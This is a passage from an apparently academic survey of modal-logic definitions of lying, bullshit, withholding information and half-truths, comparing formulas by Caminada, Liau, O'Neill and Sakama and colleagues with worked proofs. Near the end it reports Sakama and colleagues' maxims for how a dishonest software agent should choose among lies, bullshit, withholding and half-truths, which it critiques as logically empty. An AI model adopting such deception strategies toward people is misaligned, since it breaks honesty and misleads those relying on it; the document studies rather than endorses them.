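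To see how this helps with the paradox, let s be the sentence "I am lying", read as L1, so that s is true exactly when the speaker is lying about s. Suppose he utters s. If he knew s, then s would be true, so he would be uttering something he does not know. That could not be s, which he would know, or ¬s, which he cannot utter as well as s because utterances obey axiom D. So he does not know s. He is therefore uttering something he does not know, which makes s true without contradiction. The solution is a little fragile, though, because if he knew what he was uttering and knew that s is equivalent to his lying, he could go through the same steps and would end up knowing s after all.

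L2 is the closest of the three to ordinary lying, but it requires the statement to be false, because K_a ¬p implies ¬p. Ibbieta told the guards that Gris was in the cemetery, believing this was false, but it turned out to be true. He therefore did not know that it was false, so under L2 he did not lie. His remark falls under L3, together with the remarks of people who have no idea whether what they say is true.

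The same thing happens with a much better known formula. In 2009 Caminada, in *Truth, Lies and Bullshit*, defined a lie as the half of L2 that deals with uttering p:

U_a p ∧ K_a ¬p

Heidenreich writes this definition with a belief operator, as C_a p ∧ B_a ¬p. He finds that it includes a statement and a belief that the statement is false, but rejects it because it lacks an addressee and an intention to deceive. Caminada's operator, however, is knowledge, and a shorter paper by Caminada, in *Truth, Lies and BS*, has the same formula and names the logic as S5. Since knowing that a statement is false requires it to be false, the definition also fails because Heidenreich wants no requirements beyond his list and rejects falsity in particular. The operator also determines whether Jacob lied when he tried to mislead the federal agents about Mary but accidentally told them the truth. He did if the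 formula uses belief, but if it uses knowledge, he only thinks he lied. Turri and Turri's participants preferred the second answer, which makes no sense in BIC.

Caminada mentions that more complex definitions include the intention that the hearer adopt the false belief, but says the simple formula is enough for his purpose, which is to contrast lies with bullshit. Later in the paper he weakens his notion of knowledge, because nobody can check at the time how long a credit crisis will last or when the oil will run out. He proposes that an agent knows p if it has an argument for p that it can defend against criticism. Knowledge in this sense can be mistaken, so a lie can be true. Heidenreich's version, which uses belief, is closer to this later account than to the formula Heidenreich quotes.

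Liau (2000), in *Logical Systems for Reasoning about Multi-agent Belief, Information Acquisition and Trust*, had already defined lying in terms of belief. He calls agent a an intentional liar if a utters p and believes ¬p (U_a p ∧ B_a ¬p), and an irresponsible liar if a utters p without believing it (U_a p ∧ ¬B_a p). Despite the name, the formula for an intentional liar has no intention operator. By axiom D, someone who believes ¬p does not believe p, so every intentional liar is also an irresponsible one. The estate agent is both, while his colleague who never checks anything is only an irresponsible liar. Liau defines an honest agent as one who believes whatever he utters.

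Liau needed these notions to define trust. The customer b cautiously trusts the estate agent a about p when

B_b((U_a p → B_a p) ∧ (B_a p → p))

A hearer may believe that a speaker would say p only if he believed it, and that he would believe it only if it were true. If she then hears him say that the flat is renovated, she infers that he believes it is, and from this that it is. A lie told to such a hearer produces these two beliefs in turn, and the definitions that add an intention differ mainly over which of them the liar must intend to produce.

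### Adding a hearer and an intention

Barry O'Neill's definition, from a talk he gave in 2000 and wrote up in 2003, looks like Liau's with a hearer added:

C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p

The difference is in the communication operator. As Sakama and colleagues report, O'Neill built on the logic of intentional communication and gave C_ab the following property, where B* stands for common belief between a and b, meaning that both believe something, both believe that both believe it, and so on:

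C_ab p ↔ B* I_a(C_ab p ∧ B_b B_a p)

When a communicates p to b, it is common belief between them that a intends to be communicating p and intends b to believe that a believes p. So a believes that he has these intentions, and since agents in this logic are never wrong about their own intentions, he does have them. O'Neill's formula for lying therefore implies I_a B_b B_a p, even though that condition does not appear in it.

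This helpfully excludes the estate agent who names an absurd price as a joke, because the customer does not think he wants her to believe he means it. Less helpfully, it also excludes an estate agent who lies in earnest but whose customer takes the lie for a joke. They have no common belief about what he intends, so in O'Neill's sense he has not communicated anything to her and has not lied. Whether he has lied therefore depends partly on the hearer, although not on whether she believes him. The carpenter who sees through the remark about the parquet still understands what the estate agent is trying to do, so the remark still counts as a lie.

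Heidenreich instead objects to the intention condition in O'Neill's definition, though he accepts its conditions on the statement, the addressee and the speaker's belief that p is false. O'Neill's liar intends the hearer to believe that the liar believes p, rather than to believe p itself. Heidenreich calls this a small inconsistency in an otherwise well-thought-out definition.

Pan, Cao and Sui (2007), in *A Formal System for Lies Based on Speech Acts in Multi-Agent Systems*, also work with the hearer's opinion of the speaker. They point out that speech act theory requires sincerity, which designers of multi-agent systems cannot guarantee. They use the formula S(x) for "utterance x is sincere" and distinguish two kinds of lie. In a direct lie, the speaker does not believe S(x) and intends the hearer to believe S(x) because of x. In an indirect lie, the speaker believes S(x) but intends the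 hearer to conclude from it something else that the speaker does not believe.

Together, the two definitions cover much more than the traditional one. Mary tells an indirect lie when she answers a question about her ex-boyfriend by saying, truthfully, that he has been ill, though most philosophers would say that she misled her boyfriend without lying. The careless colleague probably tells a direct lie, since he does not believe what he says and presumably knows that he doesn't. Pan and colleagues start from the idea that a liar tries to produce beliefs he thinks are false, but their definitions require only that he not hold those beliefs himself.

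Firozabadi and Jones, who were working on trust between trading partners, define lying by its result instead of the liar's intention. In their definition, a lies when ¬B_a p ∧ E_a(Δ, B_b p), where Δ means that a document or other information reaches b. In words, a does not believe p and makes b believe p by getting the message to b. An attempt that fails to make b believe p is therefore not a lie, so nobody lied to the carpenter. Sakama and colleagues say that the definition meets none of the four traditional conditions, which is a bit harsh, since delivering a message to b is close to making a statement to an addressee. But the definition clearly describes a kind of deception, not lying.

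### The traditional definition as a formula

The formula that Heidenreich passes in full comes from Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2010), in *A logical account of lying*, and the same three authors kept it in their longer paper on dishonesty:

Lie_ab(p) = C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_b p

This definition expresses the traditional definition of lying in BIC. C_ab p represents the statement and its addressee, B_a ¬p the untruthfulness, and I_a B_b p the intention to deceive. The definition does not require p to be false or b to believe p, so by this definition both Ibbieta and the man who tried to fool the carpenter lied.

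In Don Fallis's wording of the traditional analysis, which Pepp quotes in *Truth Serum, Liar Serum, and Some Problems about Saying what You Think is False*, the speaker intends the hearer to believe p on the basis of his saying it. The formula includes the saying and the intention but leaves out this connection between them. If the estate agent tells the customer that the flat is renovated, but assumes that she will give his word no weight and relies on forged invoices to convince her, then Lie_ab(p) is true but Fallis's third condition is not met. I am not sure whether the formula or the traditional analysis gets this case wrong, since many people would call the remark a lie anyway.

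### The crime boss and the informant

The case that made Sakama and colleagues add another definition is the one about the crime boss a who tells an informant b, in their version an undercover FBI agent, that there are no informants in his organization (p). Because he intends to deceive b about truthfulness but not about truth, Lie_ab(p) is false. To include the case, they define a lie about truthfulness:

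Lie^B_ab(p) = C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_b B_a p

A wider definition, Lie*_ab(p), is the disjunction Lie_ab(p) ∨ Lie^B_ab(p), which is true if the speaker has at least one of the two intentions. In a 2008 article, Mahon considered the traditional definition and this wider one the two best available.

Anyone who models the crime boss in BIC has to stipulate that I_a B_b p is false, because his lack of this intention is not a theorem. The logic allows an agent to believe that b rejects p and also to intend that b believe p. It has to allow this, since an estate agent with a sceptical customer is in that position. The estate agent hopes to change the customer's mind, whereas the boss knows that he can't change the informant's. BIC has no operator for time, so it cannot express this difference.

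Each intention can occur without the other. The boss has only the intention about truthfulness. In the opposite case, a customer thinks an estate agent is both a habitual liar and badly misinformed. The estate agent knows this and tells her that the flat is renovated, expecting her to infer that he believes it is not and that he is mistaken. He intends her to believe that the flat is renovated, but he does not intend her to think that he believes it. This is a lie under the traditional definition, but not under definitions that require the intention about truthfulness, such as the one Bernard Williams favoured.

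The two kinds of lie are closer than they look. Suppose that anyone who communicates p also communicates that he believes p, the optional convention C_ab p → C_ab B_a p. Then whoever lies about truthfulness on p also tells an ordinary lie about truth on the different sentence B_a p. The proof takes one line for each part of the definition:

1. C_ab p is true, so by the convention C_ab B_a p is true.
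2. B_a ¬p is true, so by axiom D ¬B_a p is true, and by axiom 5 B_a ¬B_a p is true.
3. I_a B_b B_a p is true already.

These are the three parts of Lie_ab(B_a p). On the traditional definition, the crime boss is lying about what he thinks, though not about whether there are informants. People who insist that he is lying and people who keep the traditional definition may therefore have little left to argue about.

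O'Neill's definition fails Heidenreich's test because Heidenreich took his list from the traditional definition of lying. It would have passed if Heidenreich had used the wider definition, which Mahon also defends. In O'Neill's logic, C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p implies I_a B_b B_a p, so every lie in his sense satisfies the conditions of Lie^B_ab(p) and therefore of Lie*_ab(p).

The table below applies Heidenreich's conditions to all of these definitions, including several he does not grade. All of the definitions require some kind of statement or message.

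| Definition | Formula | Addressed to b | a believes p is false | a intends b to believe p | Anything further |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tzouvaras, L2 for uttering p | U_a p ∧ K_a ¬p | no | yes, and knows it | no | p is false |
| Liau, intentional liar | U_a p ∧ B_a ¬p | no | yes | no | no |
| Firozabadi and Jones | ¬B_a p ∧ E_a(Δ, B_b p) | yes | no, only lacks the belief that p | no | b believes p |
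| O'Neill | C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p | yes | yes | no, intends B_b B_a p | b recognises the intention |
| Pan and colleagues, direct lie | ¬B_a S(x) ∧ I_a B_b S(x) | yes | no, only lacks the belief that x is sincere | no, intends B_b S(x) | b is to believe S(x) because of x |
| Caminada | U_a p ∧ K_a ¬p | no | yes, and knows it | no | p is false |
| Sakama and colleagues, about truth | C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_b p | yes | yes | yes | no |
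| Sakama and colleagues, about truthfulness | C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_b B_a p | yes | yes | no, intends B_b B_a p | no |

Philosophers have proposed many more definitions. In *Logical Definitions of Lying*, Sakama (2011) took twelve from Mahon's survey, translated them into a modal logic of belief and intention, and compared them to find which had the best logical and empirical support. Sakama's later paper with Caminada and Herzig uses only the two that Mahon preferred.

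### What follows from the definition

With the definition in BIC, one can prove theorems about lying instead of relying on examples. Three of the theorems that Sakama and colleagues prove are discussed in detail below.

The first is that a single lie makes a whole conjunction a lie. Suppose the estate agent lies to the customer on p, that the flat is renovated, and also tells her q, that it is near the station, which he believes and wants her to believe. Then he lies on p ∧ q:

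1. C_ab p and C_ab q are true, so C_ab(p ∧ q) is true, because the communication operator is normal.
2. B_a ¬p is true. If p is false then "p and q" is false, and belief is closed under consequence, so B_a ¬(p ∧ q) is true.
3. I_a B_b p and I_a B_b q are true, so he intends her to believe p and to believe q. Believing both is equivalent to believing their conjunction, so I_a B_b(p ∧ q) is true.

The proof never uses his belief that q is true, so the result would hold even if he had no idea where the station was. The converse does not hold. A job applicant who can only type, but claims to be skilled at both typing and technical writing, lies on the conjunction but not on the typing. Similarly, a seller who adds one false claim to a long, otherwise accurate description lies on the description as a whole, and a buyer who learns only that the description was a lie doesn't know which part to disregard.

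Next, liars believe that they are lying, or Lie_ab(p) → B_a Lie_ab(p). Each part of the definition is something the speaker is aware of:

1. C_ab p implies B_a C_ab p, by the bridge axiom for belief about communication.
2. B_a ¬p implies B_a B_a ¬p, by axiom 4.
3. I_a B_b p implies B_a I_a B_b p, by the bridge axiom for belief about intention.
4. Beliefs combine, so B_a(C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_b p) is true, which is B_a Lie_ab(p).

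The same steps show that a lie about truthfulness also has this property. No agent in BIC can lie without noticing. This suits a theory of deliberate deceit, but it excludes people who half-persuade themselves that they are only exaggerating.

The third theorem concerns lying to oneself. BIC allows a speaker and a hearer to be the same agent, for instance when somebody writes a diary, so Lie_aa(p) is a legitimate formula. It is also a consistent one, unless one adds a principle that Sakama and colleagues call rational balance, after a phrase of Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's. An agent is rationally balanced on a sentence if, when he believes it, he does not intend to stop believing it. For the sentence ¬p this is

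B_a ¬p → ¬I_a ¬B_a ¬p

Suppose that a is balanced on ¬p and lies to himself on p.

1. Lie_aa(p) includes B_a ¬p and I_a B_a p.
2. By axiom D, believing p implies not believing ¬p. Intention is closed under consequence, so I_a B_a p gives I_a ¬B_a ¬p.
3. Rational balance together with B_a ¬p gives ¬I_a ¬B_a ¬p.

The last two lines contradict each other, so a rationally balanced agent cannot lie to himself. This result depends mostly on the assumption of rational balance, which practically amounts to saying that people do not try to talk themselves out of their own beliefs. Philosophers who describe self-deception as lying to oneself are describing people who do try to. The theorem shows that such people are not rationally balanced.

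Some smaller results restrict what can be a lie. Nobody can lie by asserting a logical truth, because he would have to believe it false, or a contradiction, because he could not communicate it. Nor can anyone lie about both p and ¬p, even to different hearers. If an estate agent tells one customer that the flat is renovated and another that it isn't, at most one of these statements is a lie, since he cannot believe both of them false. Nobody can sincerely say "the flat is renovated, but I don't believe it", but under the traditional definition someone can lie by saying it. The sentence cannot be used for a lie about truthfulness, because the speaker would have to intend the hearer to think he has a contradictory state of mind.

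### Lies with an objective

People rarely lie for the sake of the false belief alone. The estate agent wants the customer to think that the flat is renovated so that she will make an offer. Sakama and colleagues had already sorted lies into offensive and defensive ones in 2010, according to the intention behind them, and their later paper defines a lie on p with an objective q:

O-Lie_ab(p, q) = I_a B_b q ∧ ¬B_a B_b q ∧ B_a B_b(p → q) ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ C_ab p

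Their example is a salesperson a who wants a customer b to buy a product. Let p be "the product is of high quality" and q be "I will buy it", where "I" is the customer. The salesperson intends b to believe q and does not think b believes it yet. He thinks b believes that she will buy the product if its quality is high. He believes the quality is not high, but tells her that it is. All five parts of the formula are then true. The formula has to represent the decision to buy as a belief, because BIC has no operator for what the customer does.

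Sakama and colleagues deliberately leave out the intention I_a B_b p. They give the example of a woman who tells a telephone salesperson that she has something on the stove. She doesn't necessarily care whether he believes this, as long as he believes that she can't talk. The objective also need not be false, since the salesperson may be right that the customer is going to buy.

If the objective is the statement itself, p → q becomes p → p, which everyone believes automatically, and the formula reduces to Lie_ab(p) ∧ ¬B_a B_b p. This is an ordinary lie told when the speaker does not think the hearer already believes p. Sakama and colleagues reason that lying would be pointless if the hearer already believed p. This seems to overlook lies told to maintain a belief. For example, a customer who already believes a flat is renovated may be starting to doubt it, and the estate agent may lie to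 keep her from changing her mind.

Heidenreich describes these as more specialised versions of the definition of lying, but in general O-Lie_ab(p, q) does not imply Lie_ab(p). Without the intention about p, the formula covers too much because of B_a B_b(p → q), which is meant to express that the lie would lead the hearer to the objective. In propositional logic, p → q is true whenever p is false, so a hearer who believes ¬p also believes p → q for every q, however irrelevant.

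The estate agent's joke about the price of a flat counts as a lie with an objective. The customer knows that the price p is absurd, and the agent knows that she knows. He wants her to think that he is funny (q), and he doesn't believe that she thinks so yet. Since he believes that she believes ¬p, B_a B_b(p → q) is true, and so are the other four parts of the definition. For lies about truthfulness, Sakama and colleagues suggest replacing B_a B_b(p → q) with B_a B_b(B_a p → q), but this variant still counts the joke as a lie, because the customer also believes that the agent does not believe the price. Restoring I_a B_b p would exclude the joke, but it would also exclude the case of the woman with the stove.

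Objectives make it possible to compare lies by size. Sakama and colleagues propose the maxim that an agent should lie as little as possible to achieve its objective. If the salesperson believes that "high quality" and "high quality and valuable" would both persuade the customer, he should claim only "high quality". They give moral reasons for this and also two selfish ones. A bigger lie is easier to detect, because it moves the hearer's beliefs further from what the speaker believes to be true, and it leaves the speaker less free in what he can say afterwards.

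### Cases that the intention excludes

The student tells the dean "I did not cheat" (p) when both know that he did. He does not intend the dean to believe p, or to believe that he himself believes p, so Lie_ab(p), Lie^B_ab(p) and their disjunction are all false. O'Neill's definition also excludes him, because O'Neill counts the intention about truthfulness as part of communicating. A definition that requires at least one of these two intentions cannot count a bald-faced lie as a lie. Such a definition also excludes the frightened witness who contradicts overwhelming evidence, if he has given up on convincing anyone.

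The formula for lies with an objective does count the student as lying, if he wants the dean to believe something new, such as that no confession is coming. But it counts him for the same bad reason that it counts the joker. The dean believes that p is false, so the conditional is trivially true.

One could drop the intention and go back to C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch 2011) also omits the intention, in a logic where a lie is an action that changes the hearer's beliefs. Without the intention, the student is a liar, but so is an actor who says false things on stage, if saying them to an audience counts as communicating them. Both communicate p, believe ¬p and have neither of the two intentions, so one cannot distinguish them by their beliefs and intentions about p. To count only the student as a liar, as Carson and his allies do, a logician would have to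 restrict C_ab p to assertions in one of their senses and write axioms for the restricted operator. O'Neill builds such a restriction into the operator, but his excludes both the student and the actor.

Lies meant for an eavesdropper are easier to formalize. Mickey tells Danny that the pick-up is at midnight to mislead the FBI agents who are tapping the phone. If a is Mickey, b is Danny and c is one of the agents, then C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_c p describes what Mickey does. This is an ordinary formula of BIC, and anyone who thinks that Mickey lied can add it to the definition. It would not cover Pinocchio, who tells the police that Tony is not in the house, because he wants Tony to believe that Pinocchio is protecting him, not that the statement is true.

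## Formal definitions of bullshit, withholding information and half-truths

The estate agent's colleague calls every flat "newly renovated" without checking. He does not lie under any definition that requires the speaker to believe his statement false, but he is not sincere either. Sakama and colleagues put such statements in a separate category, bullshit. They also define withholding information and telling half-truths, two kinds of dishonesty in which the speaker says nothing he disbelieves.

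### Bullshit

An agent a bullshits to b on p when he communicates p and believes neither p nor ¬p:

BS_ab(p) = C_ab p ∧ ¬B_a p ∧ ¬B_a ¬p

Caminada had already published a version in 2009 that used knowledge instead of belief and left out the hearer, U_a p ∧ ¬K_a p ∧ ¬K_a ¬p. This version is too broad because it includes honest mistakes. Suppose an estate agent repeats an error from the owner's brochure in good faith. He doesn't know p, because p is false, and he doesn't know ¬p, because he believes p, so he counts as a bullshitter. If the formula uses belief instead of knowledge, he counts as sincere.

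Sakama and colleagues contrast two people who talk without knowing. A financial consultant who charges by the hour doesn't mind whether his client believes that she should buy shares, as long as she takes him for an expert. A salesperson on commission may know just as little about the product, but wants the customer to believe that it is good. The salesperson's remark is intentional bullshit:

I-BS_ab(p) = BS_ab(p) ∧ I_a B_b p

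Caminada suggests that a client who cannot judge a consultant's advice as a whole should test him on a small part of the subject that she knows. The easiest way for the consultant to pass is to find out what his clients are likely to know and be well informed about that.

In BIC, an agent cannot bullshit about his own beliefs. Bullshit on B_a p would require both ¬B_a B_a p and ¬B_a ¬B_a p. By axiom 4, the first implies ¬B_a p, and by axiom 5 that implies B_a ¬B_a p, which contradicts the second. The colleague has no opinion on whether the flat is renovated, and he believes that he has none. So if he tells the customer "I think it's renovated" and wants her to believe him, he is lying about what he thinks.

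### Three ways to tell somebody something

Sakama and colleagues prove that whenever a speaker communicates p and intends the hearer to believe it, he is being intentionally sincere, lying or intentionally bullshitting:

(C_ab p ∧ I_a B_b p) ↔ I-SIN_ab(p) ∨ Lie_ab(p) ∨ I-BS_ab(p)

Here I-SIN_ab(p) stands for intentional sincere communication, C_ab p ∧ B_a p ∧ I_a B_b p. The proof goes through the speaker's possible states of opinion:

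1. Suppose that C_ab p and I_a B_b p are true. If B_a p is also true, the communication is intentionally sincere.
2. If B_a p is false and B_a ¬p is true, the speaker meets all three conditions of Lie_ab(p).
3. If B_a p and B_a ¬p are both false, he meets the conditions of I-BS_ab(p).
4. In the other direction, each of the three definitions contains C_ab p and I_a B_b p.

The categories don't overlap, because axiom D prevents an agent from believing both p and ¬p. The theorem is not very surprising, since bullshit is defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be neither true nor false. A speaker who thinks his statement is probably false is therefore in the same category as one who has no idea whether it is true.

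Two statements that are each bullshit can also form a lie together. Suppose the owner of a house had enough money to renovate only one of its two flats. The colleague knows this, but not which flat was renovated. He tells the customer that the upstairs flat is renovated (p) and that the downstairs flat is renovated (q), and he wants her to believe both. Each statement is intentional bullshit, but their conjunction satisfies Lie_ab(p ∧ q). As with the lie about the flat near the station, C_ab(p ∧ q) and I_a B_b(p ∧ q) follow from the separate statements and intentions. B_a ¬(p ∧ q) is also true, because he believes that at most one flat is renovated.

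Sakama and colleagues use a case of this form to show that bullshit on two sentences need not be bullshit on their conjunction. The axioms yield a stronger result, which implies that someone who fills a brochure with unchecked claims, wants readers to believe them all and is sure that at least one is false has lied on the brochure as a whole. A sincere author cannot be in this position in BIC, because believing each sentence implies believing their conjunction.

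### Frankfurt's bullshitter

The formal papers take the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who uses it in a different sense. In *On Bullshit*, Frankfurt (2005) retells a story in which Fania Pascal, who had just had her tonsils out, told Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. He answered in disgust that she didn't know what such a dog feels like. On Frankfurt's reading, Wittgenstein was offended that she spoke without caring whether her words were true. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, call this attitude "alethic indifference", meaning indifference to truth and falsity.

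The formula fits Pascal, who presumably had no opinion on whether her feeling matched the dog's. It fits Frankfurt's Fourth of July orator less well. The orator praises the Founding Fathers because he wants the audience to think him a patriot, and he doesn't care what they believe about history. But he may well believe everything he says, in which case his speech counts as sincere in BIC.

Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, accepts that Frankfurt's bullshitter may believe some of what he says and disbelieve other parts, but argues that anyone who says what he believes to be false is a liar, whatever his attitude to truth, so only statements the speaker neither believes nor disbelieves need separate treatment. This is a fair defence of the formula when the speaker disbelieves what he says, but not when he happens to believe it. Suppose the colleague has, for once, seen the builders at work. He believes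 that this flat is renovated, but he would have said so anyway, and a customer who knew that would have no reason to rely on him.

BIC seems unable to express "he would have said so in any case". The obvious formula, B_a ¬p → C_ab p ("if he believed the flat unrenovated, he would still say it was renovated"), fails because a conditional in propositional logic is true whenever its second part is true. The formula is therefore true of everybody who says p, however scrupulous. A definition of indifference needs a conditional about what the speaker would do if his beliefs were different.

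The formula also covers people who are not bullshitting. A quiz contestant who doesn't know the capital of Estonia may guess "Tallinn". She communicates a sentence that she neither believes nor disbelieves, but nobody would call this bullshit, because everyone knows that contestants guess. Webber argues that bullshit requires an intention to hide that one is speaking without regard to truth, and the contestant has no such intention. Sakama and colleagues mention in passing a variant of intentional bullshit that comes close to this condition, with I_a B_b B_a p in place of I_a B_b p. It excludes the contestant and includes the consultant who charges by the hour, at least if he wants his client to think he believes his own advice. This variant is better than either of their main definitions, though it still excludes the orator.

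*What's Wrong with Bullshit* (2024) argues that Frankfurt's account cannot explain "truth-tracking" bullshit, such as graphs that are literally true but present the data deceptively. Adding an indifference operator to BIC would therefore not settle what bullshit is.

### Withholding information

Let p now be "the last tenant left because of the noisy neighbours", an example adapted from Heidenreich. The estate agent believes p, does not tell the customer, and intends her not to believe it. Sakama and colleagues define this as withholding p:

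WI_ab(p) = ¬C_ab p ∧ B_a p ∧ I_a ¬B_b p

In 2010 Sakama and Caminada had used a slightly different formula. Heidenreich gives it as ¬C_ab ¬p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_b p, where the withheld fact is ¬p. With p as the withheld fact, as in the later definition, it becomes

¬C_ab p ∧ B_a p ∧ I_a B_b ¬p

The later definition changes only the intention. The earlier one requires the estate agent to want the customer to believe that the tenant did not leave because of the noise. Now he need only want her not to believe that the noise was the reason, so the definition also covers an estate agent who hopes she never considers the question. Everyone who meets the earlier definition meets the later one, because a person who believes ¬p does not believe p, and intentions are closed under consequence.

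Heidenreich approves of the earlier version because it includes an intention to deceive. The later version is closer to Thomas Carson's description, which Sakama and colleagues quote. Carson describes withholding information as failing to offer information that would help someone acquire true beliefs or correct false ones. The husband who hides the news of the earthquake from his wife wants her to be ignorant, not mistaken, so only the later version covers his case. Carson would say that he is concealing information, because he acts to keep her from finding out, but neither version distinguishes concealing information from keeping quiet.

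A liar also withholds what he takes to be the truth. If a lies to b on p, then a withholds ¬p from b:

1. Lie_ab(p) includes C_ab p. By axiom D for communication, a does not also communicate ¬p, so ¬C_ab ¬p is true.
2. It includes B_a ¬p, which is the second part of withholding ¬p.
3. It includes I_a B_b p. Believing p implies not believing ¬p, so I_a ¬B_b ¬p is true.

The crime boss who lies only about truthfulness is an exception. He does not intend the informant to change his mind about whether there are informants, so step 3 fails.

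The formula is too broad to define a kind of dishonesty. Suppose the estate agent knows that the owner is selling because of a divorce, says nothing about it, and prefers that the customer not find out. Under the formula, he withholds the divorce just as he withholds the noise, but most people would call his silence about the divorce discretion. Sakama and colleagues report Carson's view that withholding is immoral when there is a clear expectation, promise or professional obligation to tell. They admit that BIC cannot express any of these, and give the example of a householder who doesn't tell a robber where the valuables are. Heidenreich's list of common operators includes one for what ought to be the case, which could be used to add the condition that a ought to communicate p to b, although somebody would still have to specify which facts an estate agent ought to mention.

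The formula also does not require the withheld sentence to be true. If the estate agent wrongly believes that the flat has damp and keeps quiet about it, then under the formula he withholds "the flat has damp" from the customer, even though telling her would have given her a false belief. One reason to count this as withholding is that his attitude is the same as if he had been right, but he has kept no information from her in Carson's sense.

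### Half-truths

John wants to marry his girlfriend and tells her that he has a permanent position at a company. He does not tell her that the company is almost bankrupt. She is likely to conclude that he will have a stable income, which he believes he won't. If a is John, b is his girlfriend, p is "John has a permanent position" and q is "John will have a stable income", Sakama and colleagues define his half-truth on p to reach q as

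HT_ab(p, q) = I-SIN_ab(p) ∧ ¬B_a B_b q ∧ B_a B_b(p → q) ∧ B_a ¬q ∧ ¬C_ab ¬q ∧ I_a B_b q

I-SIN_ab(p) has three parts of its own, so there are eight conditions in all:

| Condition | In John's case |
|---|---|
| C_ab p | He tells her that he has a permanent position. |
| B_a p | He believes that he has one. |
| I_a B_b p | He intends her to believe it. |
| ¬B_a B_b q | He does not think that she already believes his income will be stable. |
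| B_a B_b(p → q) | He thinks she believes that if he has a permanent position, his income will be stable. |
| B_a ¬q | He believes that it will not be. |
| ¬C_ab ¬q | He does not tell her so. |
| I_a B_b q | He intends her to believe that it will be. |

The same formula fits Mary's true remark about Valentino's illness, if she expects her boyfriend to infer that she has not seen Valentino. The first three conditions amount to intentional sincere communication, so by the exhaustiveness theorem every half-truth is a sincere statement. The last three conditions imply that the speaker is also withholding ¬q because, as with lies, intending the hearer to believe q (I_a B_b q) implies intending the hearer not to believe ¬q (I_a ¬B_b ¬q).

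The weak point is the implication p → q. Let r be "the company is almost bankrupt". In propositional logic p → q implies (p ∧ r) → q, and belief is closed under consequence. So if John thinks his girlfriend believes p → q, he also thinks she believes that a permanent position at an almost bankrupt company brings a stable income. He then has no reason to hide that the company is almost bankrupt.

Sakama and colleagues seem to have overlooked this property of the conditional. Under their definition, the conjunction of two half-truths aimed at the same conclusion is always a half-truth, because intentional sincere communication carries over to conjunctions, B_a B_b(p → q) implies B_a B_b((p ∧ r) → q), and the other conditions do not mention p. They write that the conjunction need not be a half-truth, because the two statements together might not lead the hearer to the conclusion. Their definition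 also rules out telling a half-truth by stating a logical truth ⊤, which they say is possible. Since ⊤ → q is equivalent to q, the speaker would have to believe that the hearer believes q, which another condition denies.

Caminada pointed out in 2009 that leaving information out can lead a hearer to wrong conclusions if her reasoning is nonmonotonic, meaning that new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. In classical logic, it only causes her to miss conclusions. For example, a person who hears that Tweety is a bird will conclude that Tweety can fly, and will withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin.

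An earlier formula by Sakama and colleagues, which they first published in 2010 as a definition of deception and which Sakama later relabelled as half-truth, takes account of this. Instead of B_a B_b(p → q), it has

B_a B_b(p ∧ ¬B_b ¬q → q) ∧ B_a ¬B_b ¬q

John thinks his girlfriend will conclude that his income is stable unless she believes it is unstable, and he thinks she doesn't believe that now. News of the bankruptcy would probably make her believe it, so he has a reason to keep quiet. This version is longer than the later one, but it better represents what John is doing.

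Both versions require the speaker to believe that the conclusion is false, but Webber describes speakers who use a true statement to suggest something they have no opinion about. For example, the colleague might truthfully say that builders were in the flat last month so that the customer infers it has been renovated, even though he doesn't know what the builders did. In BIC, this is ordinary sincere communication. It is neither a half-truth nor bullshit on p, and he is not withholding anything he believes about the renovation.

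### Maxims for dishonest agents

Sakama and colleagues go on to recommend how a dishonest agent should choose among these acts. They start from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation. A liar breaks Grice's rule against saying what one believes to be false, a bullshitter the rule against saying things without adequate evidence, and somebody who withholds information or tells a half-truth the rule to be as informative as the conversation requires. Their own maxims are for agents who are going to break one of these rules anyway:

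- Lie, bullshit and withhold no more than the objective requires.
- Do not lie if bullshit would achieve the objective.
- Do not lie or bullshit if withholding information would achieve it.
- Do not lie, bullshit or withhold if a half-truth would achieve it.

They give no maxim for keeping half-truths small, because a speaker who includes more true information in a half-truth conceals less.

They also write the maxims as nine formulas about acts with an objective. O-Lie_ab(p, q) is a lie on p with the objective that b believe q, and O-WI_ab(r, q) is the withholding of r with the same objective. The preference for withholding over lying becomes

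B_a(O-Lie_ab(p, q) → B_b q) ∧ B_a(O-WI_ab(r, q) → B_b q) → ¬O-Lie_ab(p, q)

The idea is that if a believes that the lie would work and that withholding would work too, he does not tell the lie. Unfortunately, the formula permits every lie that BIC permits:

1. Suppose that a tells the lie, so O-Lie_ab(p, q) is true. All its parts are about a's own beliefs, intentions and communication, so a believes that he is telling it.
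2. If he also believes O-Lie_ab(p, q) → B_b q, then he believes that b believes q.
3. But O-Lie_ab(p, q) includes ¬B_a B_b q, which means that he does not believe this.

The first condition of the formula already implies that a is not telling the lie, whether or not withholding would work. The formula is therefore a theorem of BIC, and even an agent who lies at every opportunity satisfies it. The same argument applies to the other eight formulas, since every act with an objective includes ¬B_a B_b q. Sakama and colleagues mean that the customer does not believe q before the lie and will believe it afterwards, but BIC cannot distinguish before from after. The maxims are usable as advice in English, but programming these formulas into an agent would not change its behaviour.

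They derive a scale of trust from the maxims, with lying as the least trusted, followed by bullshit, withholding information and half-truths. If agents follow the maxims, an agent willing to lie is also willing to do the other three, but an agent caught telling a half-truth may still be trusted not to lie. Their example is a lawyer who presents only facts that favour the client and withholds the rest, but would never lie or bullshit.

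They add that catching an agent in a half-truth is no evidence that it is willing to withhold information. This conflicts with their theorem that any agent that tells a half-truth to reach q is withholding ¬q.

### Whether misleading is better than lying

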